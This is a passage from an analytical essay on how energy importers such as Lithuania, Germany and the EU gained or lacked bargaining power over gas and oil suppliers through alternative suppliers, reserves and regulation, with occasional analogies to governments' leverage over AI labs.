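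The method can't remove every other influence on price. The most dependent countries were mostly small, many had been in the Soviet bloc, and their pipelines ran east. If Gazprom charged them more for political reasons, or because they had no access to western gas exchanges, some of the extra charge would appear as an effect of dependence.

Hinchey also estimates that Latvia would pay Gazprom around 11 per cent less if it bought 20 per cent of its gas from Norway. In the published version, she concludes that both Latvia and Estonia could get substantial discounts by buying through the Klaipėda terminal, which had enough capacity for 90 per cent of Baltic demand. She reads Lithuania's discount as consistent with her estimates, and calculates that it more than covered the terminal's yearly cost. But Lithuania got roughly twice the discount she estimates for Latvia, while buying about the same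 share of its gas from Norway. So even if her estimate is right, other causes could explain much of Lithuania's discount.

### Other reasons for Gazprom to cut its price

Lithuania was putting pressure on Gazprom in several ways at once. In 2012 it brought a €1.45 billion arbitration claim in Stockholm, arguing that Gazprom had unlawfully changed the price formula after buying into Lietuvos Dujos in 2004. It was also forcing Gazprom to give up its share of the pipelines. In September 2012 the European Commission opened an antitrust case against Gazprom, partly because of a Lithuanian complaint. All of this was under way by the end of 2012, the year Lithuania signed for the ship, so the timing alone can't show which of them worked.

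The arbitration claim is probably the most serious rival explanation for the discount, since compensation backdated to 2013 looks a lot like a partial settlement. Lithuanian media speculated that the country's gas company had promised in return to withdraw an arbitration case against Gazprom. The state's own €1.45 billion claim continued until June 2016, when the tribunal dismissed it, saying that it couldn't determine what a fair price would have been, according to AP's *Lithuania loses $1.6B compensation claim against Gazprom*. The tribunal did find that Gazprom had a conflict of interest as both supplier and shareholder, as Interfax Energy reports in *Lithuania puts brave face on Gazprom judgment*. But Gazprom didn't know in 2014 that it would win, and a discount may have looked cheaper than the risk of a €1.45 billion award.

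The dispute over the pipelines may have caused part of the surcharge that the discount later removed. The political scientist Agnia Grigas writes in Natural Gas World that Gazprom raised Lithuania's price to one of the highest in Europe once the government showed that it meant to apply the EU's rules on pipeline ownership. Lithuania had also paid more than Latvia and Estonia, neither of which had a terminal. A country that seeks independence from its supplier may have to pay more for a few years before its price falls.

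The Christian Science Monitor's *Gazprom cuts gas price for Lithuania amid new LNG supplies* treats the cut mainly as an attempt to avoid action by the Commission. Gazprom did have a reason to look reasonable in Brussels that spring. But it could also reach a deal with a customer that had no alternative supplier. In November 2012 Bulgaria, which bought nearly all its gas from Russia, got about 20 per cent off, as large a discount as Lithuania's, and in return committed itself to South Stream, a pipeline that Gazprom wanted to build through the country. *Market power and long-term gas contracts* (Chyong, Reiner and Aggarwal, 2021) explains that the Commission later objected to Gazprom's use of gas contracts to obtain such commitments.

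Falling oil prices explain much of the later drop in Lithuania's gas price, but almost none of the discount agreed in May 2014. Gazprom's contracts linked the price of gas to that of oil, which was still above $100 a barrel at the time and collapsed only in the following months. By November 2015, the Gazprom price reported by LRT was equivalent to about $200 per thousand cubic metres, a little over half the discounted price. Lithuania would have received most of that fall without a terminal, so crediting the terminal with the whole drop in gas bills between 2014 and 2016 exaggerates its effect. Schulte leaves it to later research to separate the effect of the terminal from that of oil prices.

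Grigas names the terminal as the main factor, and Molis and Česnakas think the legal disputes also mattered. That seems about right. In the spring of 2014, the ship was due within months, while the court and the Commission were both still years from a decision. No source convincingly shows how much of the 20 per cent each factor accounted for.

### Germany and the cut-offs of 2022

Germany seemed to be in a much better position. It bought gas from Norway and the Netherlands as well as Russia, and its companies could trade on liquid western European exchanges. This helped keep its prices down. From 2009 to 2014 Gazprom charged Lithuania 9.5 per cent more than Germany, according to Molis and Česnakas. But in 2021 Germany still relied on Russia for more than half of its gas, and it had no LNG terminal of its own. Companies had discussed building one at Wilhelmshaven since the 1970s, but it always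 looked like a waste of money because pipeline gas was cheap.

A buyer can get a good price if it can switch a small part of its purchases to another supplier, but it has to be able to replace nearly all of them to survive without the original one. Germany could switch enough of its gas purchases to bargain over price but not enough to do without Russia, and the difference was easy to overlook while Russian gas kept flowing.

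Gazprom reduced deliveries to Europe in the summer of 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. In the spring of 2022 Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused, as Kalanta recounts in *Managing the Energy Price Crisis in Lithuania* (2025). That summer Gazprom cut the flow through Nord Stream, the main pipeline to Germany, and then stopped it. Explosions wrecked the pipeline in September. Germany opened a floating terminal at Wilhelmshaven in December 2022, after less than a year's work. The terminal helped replace the lost gas but came too late to win any concession from Gazprom.

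Lithuania had banned Russian gas in April 2022, on its own initiative. It was able to because it had a gas import terminal, which it had used mostly as insurance. Kalanta reports that Lithuania still imported around 70 per cent of the energy it consumed in 2020, and that 96 per cent of those imports came from Russia. These figures cover oil and other fuels as well as gas, but they suggest that Lithuania had spent years using its alternatives to get better terms from Russia, and it stopped buying only when the politics changed.

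The terminal did not protect Lithuanians from high gas prices. Europe's benchmark gas price, usually around €20 per megawatt-hour before 2021, averaged more than €120 in 2022 and peaked near €340 that August. LNG sellers can ship to whoever pays most, so European buyers outbid poorer countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh for cargoes. Kalanta describes Lithuanian households and firms suffering first from their reliance on Russian energy and then from relying on EU energy markets.

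Lithuania's LNG purchases in 2014 were far too small to affect the world price. When a whole continent turned to LNG within a single year, the price rose for every buyer. An alternative supplier can therefore help each buyer much less when many need it at once. For AI, this problem applies more to chips than to models. Any number of countries can download the same open-weight model, but they would then compete for the chips to run it.

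### From Russian gas to American

Much of the gas that replaced Russian supplies came from the United States. The US share of the EU's LNG imports rose from a little over a quarter in 2021 to more than half in 2025. The pipeline route from Russia through Ukraine closed on 1 January 2025, when the transit contract expired.

American gas is a safer supply than Russian gas in some respects. Many private companies sell it, so a European buyer whose cargo fails to arrive can look for another, whereas a pipeline has one seller. But all those companies answer to the US government, which has to approve most of their exports. In January 2024 the Biden administration paused new approvals for about a year, mainly for domestic reasons. European buyers of American AI also have several competing sellers that all answer to the US government.

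In July 2025 the EU accepted a trade deal under which most of its exports to the United States would face a 15 per cent tariff. It also said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by the end of 2028, or $250 billion a year, roughly three times what it had been buying. The pledge was never very realistic, since private companies decide where Europe's gas comes from and the European Commission can't order them to buy American. It is still discouraging evidence about bargaining power, because Europe had found a second supplier in the United States, and the US government used the threat of tariffs to get a promise of still larger purchases.

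The deal didn't bring much security either. In January 2026 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on eight European countries that opposed American control of Greenland, then withdrew the threat within days. The European Parliament responded to the threat by suspending its work on approving the trade deal. The threat didn't involve gas, but it reminded European governments that their new supplier's government could also tie trade to unrelated demands.

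In the same month, EU governments gave final approval to a law that bans Russian LNG from the start of 2027 and Russian pipeline gas from that autumn. There are strong reasons for the law while the war in Ukraine continues, but it leaves the EU with worse alternatives to American gas, because the EU can't use the option of returning to Russian gas to bargain with American suppliers. The EU can still buy from Norway, Qatar and Algeria, and renewable power reduces its need for gas. Kalanta thinks Lithuania's own policy has moved toward renewables since the crisis.

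### When an alternative counts

Latvia shares a border and a pipeline with Lithuania, yet in 2015 it bought nothing from the Klaipėda terminal. Gazprom controlled the Latvian national utility, which had exclusive rights over the country's gas supply and pipelines until 2017 and refused to buy from Lithuania. Lithuania would have had the same problem if it had not broken up Lietuvos Dujos in 2013, because Gazprom could have used its influence over the network to keep the terminal's gas out. According to the summary of Pakalkaite's *Lithuania’s Strategic Use of EU Energy Policy Tools*, Lithuania could have asked for an exemption from the EU's pipeline rules but chose not to. A health ministry with a good open-weight model but no data centre to run it in would be in Latvia's position, with an alternative it could not use.

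Chyong and colleagues' gas market model shows how much these connections matter. They simulated 2021 to 2026 and asked how far Gazprom could profitably raise prices above the western European benchmark by withholding supply.

| Country | Simulated price above the benchmark | Alternatives to Gazprom in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 224% | none until a pipeline from Greece opens |
| Estonia | 31% | LNG through its neighbours |
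| Poland | 18% | own LNG terminal, pipelines from Germany |
| Lithuania | 17% | own LNG terminal, pipeline from Poland |
| Latvia | 17% | LNG through its neighbours |

Adding the Greek pipeline in 2026 lowered Bulgaria's simulated price from $15.73 per million British thermal units to $5.61. The researchers conclude that access to LNG is not enough unless gas can also flow in both directions between neighbouring countries. The model assumes normal commercial behaviour, so its results barely apply to 2022, when Russia gave up enormous revenue for political ends.

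The same simulations help to explain why a half-empty terminal can be useful, and why its use in a quiet year would probably understate its value. If Gazprom prices competitively, the pipeline between Poland and Lithuania runs at 0.4 per cent of its capacity towards Lithuania. If Gazprom holds back supply, the figure rises to 21.6 per cent.

Size and timing explain most of the difference between Lithuania in 2014 and Germany in 2022. The Klaipėda terminal could eventually import more gas than Lithuania used, so a threat to buy nothing from Gazprom was believable. Germany's other suppliers could not have replaced Russian gas at short notice. Gazprom could also see, before negotiating, that Lithuania had signed a lease for an import ship and that the ship was being built. The three Baltic states had discussed a shared terminal for years, but there is no sign that the talks alone had lowered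 anyone's price.

In the agreement of May 2014, Gazprom conceded only on price. It charged less and paid compensation for past prices, but went on producing and transporting gas as before. Lithuania also demanded that Gazprom give up its share of the pipelines, its only demand about how the company ran its business. Gazprom sold its stake in Lietuvos Dujos in June 2014, months before the terminal opened, because EU law required it.

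## What did oil and gas reserves buy in a crisis?

A country that can't switch suppliers in time can still run for a while on fuel it bought earlier. The modern system of oil reserves goes back to October 1973, when Arab producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands because those two countries supported Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within three months. In November the European Community and Japan issued statements closer to the Arab position, and the producers then eased the cuts for most of these countries. The producers had used oil to change their customers' foreign policy, and in 1974 a group of importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) to withstand the next supply cut together.

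### The 90-day rule

IEA members that are net oil importers must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of the previous year's net imports. A country with net imports of 1 million barrels a day needs 90 million barrels. The US government keeps crude in salt caverns in Texas and Louisiana, Germany has a special agency to hold stocks, and Britain requires oil companies to hold them. Oil that companies keep for ordinary business also counts towards the 90 days, so some of the total isn't spare. In March 2026, members had emergency stocks of over 1.2 billion barrels, plus 600 million that companies held under government obligation, according to the IEA (2026).

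Under the founding treaty, members must cut consumption and share oil if the group loses 7 per cent of its supply. Joint releases have used a looser procedure, in which the agency's staff estimate the shortfall, member governments agree on a total, and each country chooses how to contribute. It can sell oil from its own tanks, let companies hold less than the usual minimum, or pump more.

Members had made such releases five times before 2026: in 1991 as the Gulf War began, in 2005 after Hurricane Katrina, in 2011 during Libya's civil war, and twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. The two releases in 2022 totaled about 182 million barrels. None of the five was a response to an embargo like the one in 1973.

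### Twenty days of oil

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran began attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Persian Gulf. About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the strait in 2025, around a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade. By 11 March exports through it were below 10 per cent of normal. That day all 32 members of the International Energy Agency agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency reserves, the largest release in the agency's history.

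That is 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. The flow never stopped completely. It averaged 2.7 million barrels a day from March to May, according to the IEA's *How global oil supplies have readjusted to help fill the huge gap* (2026). The same analysis estimates that Middle Eastern producers had lost more than 1.3 billion barrels of supply by late June, or about 11 million a day. This daily loss is smaller than the fall in traffic because some oil left by other routes.

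| Daily rate | How long 400 million barrels would last |
|---|---|
| 20 million barrels (all normal traffic through the strait) | 20 days |
| 17.3 million (average fall in traffic, March to May) | 23 days |
| 11 million (average loss of supply to late June) | 36 days |
| 2.5 million (actual rate of emergency release in May) | 160 days |

The last row shows the practical limit on reserves, which is how fast pumps, pipelines and sales procedures let oil leave storage. In May, the emergency release replaced only about a seventh of the missing traffic. It also started slowly. According to the plans members sent the IEA (2026), those in Asia and Oceania could release oil immediately, but those in Europe and the Americas would start only at the end of March.

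The world's inventories, including commercial stocks, fell by an average of 3.8 million barrels a day, about a third of the lost supply. In March, oil trading executive Felipe Elink Schuurman had expected them to fall by at most 4 to 6 million barrels a day, against a crude deficit of 5 to 8 million.

Most of the adjustment came from elsewhere. Saudi Arabia sent more crude through a pipeline to the Red Sea, where its exports rose from 2 million to more than 5 million barrels a day. American oil exports in May were nearly a quarter higher than a year earlier, partly because the United States was emptying its own stocks. The timing was also lucky, because before the war the IEA had expected a surplus of 3.7 million barrels a day in 2026. Demand in the second quarter was almost 5 million barrels a day lower than a year earlier, a drop twice as large as the emergency release in May.

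### Prices, and what was left in the tanks

Crude cost about $73 a barrel in mid-February, according to the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). Brent, the main international benchmark, reached $119.50 on 9 March. It was around $92 when the IEA announced the release two days later, and back above $102 by 16 March. Reuters' *IEA could release more oil stocks if needed, agency chief says* (2026) reports that Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, credited the release with calming the market. Traders may well have expected the announcement, which would explain some of the earlier fall. But physical North Sea crude hit a record $144 in early April, when emergency oil was already reaching buyers. It would presumably have gone higher without the release, though nobody can measure by how much.

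Members eventually pledged 426 million barrels. The IEA (2026) lists 172.2 million from the United States and 79.8 million from Japan, and 28 million of the total was extra production, mostly Canadian, rather than oil from storage. Members had released about 290 million barrels by 22 July, according to *Substantial emergency crude stocks held in reserve* (Mazumder, 2026), and 325 million by early October. The pace dropped from over 2 million barrels a day to about half a million while the strait was mostly shut for a second time. Governments were probably reluctant to empty their reserves without knowing when the crisis would end.

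They still had roughly 1.1 billion barrels of public stocks in October, but not all of that was easy to use. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the American reserve was down to about 284 million barrels, its lowest level since 1982. The US energy secretary had warned that draining it too far could damage the caverns. The world had much more oil in storage, about 8.2 billion barrels before the war. Observed stocks fell by 462 million barrels from the start of the war to the end of October, according to 崔 (2026), in *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩*, which is less than 6 per cent of the pre-war total. Prices could reach records long before storage was empty because most stored oil is in ships, pipelines and refineries that need it to keep working.

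### How the oil came back

The strait first reopened after the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement on 17 June. Tankers were moving within days, and by early July oil cost less than $71 a barrel, slightly below its February price, according to Al-Monitor's *Oil falls below $71 as US-Iran talks continue, Gulf exports rebound* (2026). The truce collapsed on 8 July after Iranian attacks on ships. Gulf oil loadings fell from 20 million barrels a day at the start of July to around 12 million later in the month, according to gCaptain's *IEA Warns Oil Market Risks Mount as Hormuz Disruptions Drain Inventories* (2026).

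The second recovery was slower and came without a settlement. More ships used a route along Oman's coast, the US Navy helped some of them through, and Iran and Oman discussed a temporary corridor. By October, Gulf exports, including oil that bypassed the strait, had recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day, still 26 per cent below their pre-war level (Schuler, 2026, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*). North Sea crude fell from an October peak of $136 a barrel to about $93 in mid-November.

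Accounts since then conflict. PressTV's *Hormuz oil flows plunge nearly 50% below pre-war levels* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, cites a tracker showing that traffic through the strait fell from 13 million barrels a day in late October to 8 million by 15 November. Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026) describes Gulf shipping on 2 December as largely recovered, although five tankers had struck mines in two days.

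Holding reserves gave most importers no visible say in the June agreement between Washington and Tehran. Japan gets about nine-tenths of its crude from the Middle East and made the second-largest contribution to the release, but it was not a party to the agreement. World Oil's *Hormuz reopens, but obstacles remain as oil markets seek path to normalcy* (2026) reports that one issue still open afterwards was whether ships would have to buy insurance under Iranian rules. Japanese refiners would ultimately bear some of that cost. The American reserve may have let Washington hold out longer for better terms, but the US Navy had also blockaded Iran's ports for six weeks, so American influence is a poor guide to what a reserve alone can do.

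Reserves did help importers refuse political demands. On 9 March Iran offered safer passage to countries that expelled the American and Israeli ambassadors, a demand much like those of 1973. A government with months of oil in storage could refuse more easily than one with a few weeks' supply.

Countries with reserves also faced demands from a friendly supplier. In the autumn President Trump warned that he might ban American diesel exports unless other countries put more of their own fuel on the market. On 2 October the G7 governments agreed to release 100 million barrels, according to Abnett and Hansen's *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100 million barrels still* (2026). Trump then said of the ban, "we were never going to do it", according to the Associated Press's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026). The bluff may have achieved little. Diesel was at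 record prices, so the G7 had its own reasons to act, and it did not say whether the 100 million barrels included the 75 million still outstanding from March, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA*.

In the Hormuz crisis, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the other Gulf exporters wanted to sell but a third party stopped them, unlike in an ordinary dispute between buyer and seller. The closest parallel in AI is a home government that prevents a willing lab from serving foreign customers.

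### China's stockpile, and importers without one

China took no part in the joint release, but it had been filling its stores for years and added 111 million barrels of crude in 2025. In March it gave no sign of releasing any and told its refiners to curb fuel exports, according to The Jakarta Post's *Mideast oil shock signals supply crunch* (2026). But between February and May it cut its crude imports by 40 per cent, or 4.6 million barrels a day, which relieved nearly twice as much pressure on the world market as the IEA release did in May. The stockpile accounts for only part of the cut, because fuel use and refinery output in China also fell.

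China was acting in its own interest, and other importers benefited because it stopped bidding against them for crude. But its curb on fuel exports hurt neighbours that buy Chinese diesel and petrol.

Birol named the oil-importing developing economies of South and Southeast Asia among the worst affected. In Hanoi, motorcyclists were queuing for petrol by 10 March, the day before the IEA's decision. Such countries gain a little from other countries' reserves, since any extra oil lowers the world price, but they still have to outbid richer buyers for each cargo. Building their own reserves is expensive. For a country that imports 500,000 barrels a day, 90 days of imports at $73 a barrel would cost about $3.3 billion, not including storage.

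### Europe fills its gas stores

The IEA has no joint reserve of gas, which is much harder to store than oil. Europe stores gas mostly in old gas fields and salt caverns, which it fills in summer and draws on in winter. Before 2022 the EU left storage largely to companies, including Gazprom, and a reserve is of little use in a dispute with the company that controls it. A Gazprom subsidiary controlled Germany's largest gas store, at Rehden, which was nearly empty as the winter of 2021 began.

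In June 2022 the EU passed a law requiring member states to fill their gas stores to 80 per cent by 1 November that year and 90 per cent in later years. Stores reached about 95 per cent that November. Europe then got through the winter without rationing, helped by mild weather, lower consumption and new supplies that replaced Russian gas.

Europe was buying gas in the most expensive summer on record. Germany's gas market manager, Trading Hub Europe, bought about 50 terawatt-hours for the state at an average of around €175 per megawatt-hour, or nearly €9 billion. By the following spring, the market price had fallen below €50. A levy on German gas users covered much of the loss.

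The public target also weakened Europe's position as a buyer, because sellers knew roughly how much gas it needed and by when. In early 2025 gas for delivery that summer cost more than gas for the following winter, which removed the usual profit from storing it. The EU loosened the rule later that year, letting countries reach the 90 per cent target at any time between October and December and miss it by some margin if the market was difficult. Europe's commitment to fill its stores only added to demand, unlike Lithuania's commitment to buy Norwegian gas, which had taken sales from Gazprom.

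### Why suppliers can wait

In the bargaining formula used earlier for gas prices, a reserve raises *d*, the buyer's outside option, but only until the stock runs out. Suppose a country has a 90-day reserve and a cut-off would otherwise cost it $100 million a day. The reserve can save it up to $9 billion. If the supplier can last only 60 days without the country's money, the supplier has to settle first. If the supplier can last 200 days, the country must settle by day 90 or start losing the full $100 million a day. The outcome depends on which side can wait longer, and the supplier can often estimate the size of the reserve from published figures.

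A second supplier threatens an exporter more than a reserve does, because it takes sales away for good. A country that draws on its reserve has to refill it afterwards, quite possibly from the same seller, so the exporter recovers some of the sales it lost during the dispute, perhaps at a higher price. In the first week of the Hormuz crisis, a Reuters (2026) column predicted that rebuilding the stocks would raise both demand and prices the following year.

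A reserve makes it easier for a government to go without a supplier for a limited time, but does not by itself give the supplier a reason to change how it operates. The threat of a ban can provide that reason, and a reserve makes the threat more credible because the government loses less from a ban while the stock lasts. Similarly, a state that could keep older AI models running could more credibly threaten to shut out a lab, though the lab's reason to change would still be the loss of the market.

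### Do reserves deter embargoes?

Defenders of reserves can reply that their main benefit is deterrence, which is hard to see. An exporter gains less from cutting off customers it knows can hold out for months, and Arab producers have never repeated the embargo of 1973. But the absence of another embargo has other explanations. Oil trades on a world market, so a buyer that one exporter refuses can usually find another. High prices in the 1970s also encouraged importers to drill in Alaska and the North Sea and to build nuclear power stations, which took customers from the exporters for years.

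More recent cases count somewhat against deterrence. Iran closed the strait although IEA members had stored 1.8 billion barrels, but it was under air attack, and a government in that position may accept losses that would deter an ordinary exporter. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria on the same day in April 2022, although Poland's gas stores were about three-quarters full and Bulgaria's were less than a fifth full. The empty store at Rehden counts in favor of deterrence, because Gazprom would have had a reason to run it down if the company thought full German stores would weaken its position.

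The best evidence that reserves deter embargoes would be records showing that an exporting government had considered an embargo and dropped it because of its customers' stocks. Comparing countries with large and small reserves can't settle the question, because the countries most afraid of a cut-off tend to build the largest. It would also help to look at a reserve that shrank for reasons unrelated to any supplier. Britain lost about 70 per cent of its gas storage in 2017, when the owner of Rough, an ageing site under the North Sea, closed it on safety grounds. No supplier responded by cutting Britain off, but this is weak evidence because its main foreign supplier, Norway, had no wish to.

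## Have energy importers changed how suppliers behave, and not only what they charge?

Second suppliers and reserves helped importers pay less or hold out longer, but importers rarely used them to demand that a supplier work differently. The European Union has made such demands by law. Gazprom abandoned a large pipeline after a dispute over who could own it, and in 2018 it accepted new rules for its contracts. Exporters of liquefied gas more successfully resisted later laws on methane leaks and supply chains. By late 2026 the EU was postponing one of these laws and had cut back the other.

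### Gazprom's contracts

Gazprom's contracts in central and eastern Europe stopped customers from reselling gas across borders. A Czech company with cheap gas to spare could not sell it to a Polish one, so Gazprom could charge each country a different price. In April 2015, two and a half years after opening its antitrust case, the European Commission formally accused Gazprom of dividing up the market in this way. Arkansas Online reports that the Commission blamed the company for higher prices in five countries, including Bulgaria and Poland.

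The Russian government tried to shield Gazprom. A week after the European Commission opened its case in September 2012, President Putin signed a decree that barred strategic companies from giving information to foreign authorities, or changing contracts at their request, without the government's permission. Gazprom negotiated anyway, and on 24 May 2018 the Commission made the company's promises legally binding.

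Gazprom had to remove all restrictions on reselling its gas across borders, according to UA-Energy's *Commission imposes binding obligations on Gazprom* (2018). Some customers elsewhere in the region could ask Gazprom to deliver their gas instead to Bulgaria or the Baltic states, which had few pipelines to their neighbours. Customers could also demand prices in line with those on western European gas exchanges, and take Gazprom to arbitration if it refused. Gazprom gave up any claim for damages against its Bulgarian partners over the cancelled South Stream pipeline.

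The Commission did not fine Gazprom because it used a settlement procedure, in which a company promises to change and the regulator closes the case without ruling on whether the company broke the law. Poland's state gas company, PGNiG, had wanted financial penalties, according to Natural Gas World's *EC Approves Gazprom Anti-Trust Solution*. A fine could have reached 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or roughly $11 billion on Gazprom's 2017 revenue, but the company would probably have fought it in court for years. Under the settlement, the Commission could still fine Gazprom up to the same 10 per cent if it broke a promise, without proving a breach of competition law, according to A&L Goodbody's *Gazprom and commitments to the European Commission*.

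TASS's *EC, Gazprom reach amicable settlement to close antimonopoly probe without fines* reports that Gazprom said it was "satisfied". The company may have given up little by then, because new pipelines and gas exchanges were already making it harder to charge neighbours different prices. Between 2003 and 2005 the Commission had also got similar resale bans removed from Gazprom's Italian, Austrian and German contracts, but the company had kept them in its contracts with customers further east.

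The clearest result came in Bulgaria. In March 2020 Gazprom agreed to cut its price there by about 40 per cent, backdated to the previous August, and to link it mainly to western exchanges, where gas was very cheap at the time. It is harder to tell whether resale grew because of the settlement or new pipelines. The settlement changed the terms on which Gazprom sold gas, but gave the Commission no practical way to keep gas flowing when Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in 2022. Gazprom's commitments lasted eight years, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission ends long-running investigation by accepting Gazprom commitments*, so they expired in May 2026.

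In 2018 Gazprom had worse alternatives than Europe did. It sold about 200 billion cubic metres of gas a year to Europe and Turkey, and its first pipeline to China opened only in December 2019, supplied by separate fields in eastern Siberia. Europe couldn't have replaced Gazprom's gas quickly either, but it didn't have to, because the Commission was threatening a fine, not a ban. To avoid the Commission's jurisdiction, Gazprom would have had to give up its most profitable exports, along with the storage sites and trading companies it owned in the EU.

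### South Stream and the ownership rules

EU laws from 2009 bar a company that produces or sells gas from also controlling the pipelines that carry it, though countries could choose weaker forms of separation for some existing companies. Pipeline operators must also let competing sellers use their lines. Lithuania chose the strictest form of separation, and Hyndle-Hussein reports that it offered Gazprom about €121 million for the shares the company had to sell there.

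South Stream was a much bigger test. Gazprom planned to pipe 63 billion cubic metres of gas a year under the Black Sea to Bulgaria and on into central Europe, and to part-own the onshore pipelines as well as supply the gas in them. Russia had signed treaties with the countries along the route. In December 2013 the Commission told those that were EU members that the treaties broke EU law and needed renegotiating. The Russian government replied that the treaties took precedence. In April 2014 it also challenged the EU's pipeline ownership rules at the World Trade Organization, which largely upheld them four years later.

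The Commission could put pressure on Bulgaria, so it did not need to persuade Gazprom. In June 2014 it opened proceedings over how Bulgaria had awarded the pipeline's construction contracts. Within days the Bulgarian prime minister suspended the work, after meeting three American senators. On 1 December Putin cancelled the pipeline and blamed the EU.

The ownership rules were probably not the only cause. Western sanctions over Crimea had made it harder for Russian companies to borrow, and the oil price had fallen by more than a third since the summer, so a very expensive pipeline looked less attractive. The annexation had also made European governments less willing to compromise. The rules gave the Commission a legal reason to refuse, but it might well have exempted Gazprom in a calmer year.

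The EU also had little to lose by refusing, and it had the better alternative if there was no deal. South Stream would mostly have carried gas that Russia was already sending through Ukraine, so Europe lost no supply when Gazprom cancelled it. Bulgaria lost future transit fees, which Putin put at €400 million a year or more. A government that refuses to approve a lab's new model but leaves the older ones on sale is in a similar position, as long as the older models remain good enough.

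Gazprom then built TurkStream, a smaller pipeline that comes ashore in Turkey, where EU law doesn't apply. Bulgaria's state pipeline company owns the line that carries the gas across Bulgaria. Gazprom therefore ended up accepting the separation of pipeline ownership from gas supply that it had resisted. The rules did much less to bring in competing sellers, and most of the gas in the line was still Russian.

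### Methane from foreign wells

The EU's methane regulation, in force since August 2024, comes closest to a safety condition because it concerns how companies produce gas outside the EU. Methane, the main ingredient of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells, tanks, pipelines and ships. From January 2027, importers were to show that the producers of gas, oil and coal bought under new contracts measured and reported their leaks to a standard equivalent to the EU's, with independent checks. From August 2028, importers were also to report how much methane producers emitted per unit of fuel. A limit on that figure was meant to follow in 2030.

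American exporters say they can't supply this information. Companies mix gas from many fields before liquefying it, and Fred Hutchison, who runs the trade group LNG Allies, said European buyers had no way to find out who produced it (Colman, Munster and Schonhardt, 2026, *‘Can you help us?’*). This would be less of a problem if buyers could use certificates from audited producers instead of tracing each cargo to its wells, much as electricity customers use certificates to buy wind power.

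Cutting the leaks themselves would be fairly cheap. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2025), a campaign group, cites an estimate that exporters would pay an average of €0.07 per million British thermal units of gas to meet a methane standard in line with the regulation. That is about €0.24 per megawatt-hour, or roughly 1 per cent of the usual European gas price before 2021. The estimate may not include the full cost of tracing gas and proving its origin, which is exporters' main complaint. Some also object in principle. One oil and gas executive told Colman and colleagues that part of the industry saw the dispute as about whether Europe should regulate production worldwide.

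Forecasts of the effect on supply differ widely. Colman and colleagues describe an industry-backed study, which many EU officials dispute, that estimated 43 per cent of the EU's gas imports and 87 per cent of its crude imports were at risk. The consultancy Rystad Energy, working for an environmental group, found that the supply of compliant gas was three times what the EU imports, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *继去年8月后，全球两大化石燃料生产国美国和卡塔尔再度联手警告欧盟* (熊, 2026). Each finding favours the position of the study's funders, but both could be partly right, because much of the compliant gas may already be under contract to other buyers.

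The Commission first tried to soften the rules without changing them, signalling by June 2026 that it would advise member states not to penalise anyone before 2030. The energy ministers of the United States, Qatar, Nigeria and Algeria rejected this in a joint letter, which appears in the US Department of Energy's *U.S., Qatar, Nigeria, and Algeria Warn Proposed E.U. Methane Regulations Could Disrupt* (2026). They argued that companies would not knowingly sign contracts worth tens of billions of euros that broke the law, even if regulators promised not to enforce it. They wanted a formal delay, protection for contracts signed in the meantime and no penalties during the transition.

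That argument is partly self-serving, but it points to a problem with any rule a government doesn't mean to enforce. If the government promises not to impose fines, suppliers face much less pressure to comply, yet cautious buyers may still hesitate to sign contracts.

*Big Oil's campaign to stop EU methane restrictions is working* (Munster, 2026) reports that by late June at least 12 of the EU's 27 governments supported delaying the methane rules, including Italy, Poland, Sweden and the Netherlands. Within two weeks, more than half did. Finland's energy minister saw no point in reopening the rules, and Spain's energy minister promised to defend them. In October the Commission proposed a one-year delay. The Council of the EU, representing the member governments, supported one year (*Methane regulation*, 2026), and the European Parliament asked for three.

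EU negotiators agreed on 19 November to delay methane monitoring for energy imports by two years. Under the deal, the monitoring rules will apply from January 2029, and reporting of methane per unit of fuel will be required from August 2030, according to Pollution Online's *Methane Regulation* (2026). Importers have until May 2030 to show that their newer contracts comply, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026). Parliament approved the deal on 26 November, and only the Council's formal endorsement remains. The EU has kept the law, but no exporter has yet had to meet its monitoring standard to keep selling to the EU.

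In 2026, exporters could walk away from a deal more easily than the EU could. Iranian strikes had halted Qatari supplies, the EU's ban on Russian gas was about to begin, and by October Europe was competing with Asia for cargoes while its gas stores were low, according to The National's *World’s top LNG buyer sees Qatar supply disruption persisting into winter* (2026). The four countries behind the letter had supplied nearly half of the EU's gas imports in 2025, according to the US Department of Energy's *Kazakhstan and Guyana Join International Coalition Calling for Delay of EU Methane* (2026). The EU could have done without gas from one of them for a while, but hardly without gas from all four.

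### Qatar and the due diligence law

A second EU law from 2024, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, required large companies, including foreign ones with enough sales in the EU, to find and fix human rights and environmental problems in their supply chains. Each member state had to set its maximum fine at no less than 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. That December Saad al-Kaabi, Qatar's energy minister and the head of its state company QatarEnergy, said that Qatar would stop sending LNG to Europe if any member state imposed fines on that scale, according to The National (2024). DW calculated that 5 per cent of QatarEnergy's 2024 revenue would be $2.43 billion.

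Al-Kaabi repeated the threat in letters to the Commission and the Belgian government in May 2025. He objected particularly to the requirement that companies have a climate transition plan (Saha, 2025). In October, he and the US energy secretary warned in a joint letter that the law could also damage the trade deal Brussels and Washington had reached that summer.

The EU cut the law back substantially in February 2026. Clifford Chance (2026) estimates that the new thresholds may remove 70 per cent of the companies the law covered, and the cap on fines is also lower (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

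| | Law of 2024 | After the changes of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
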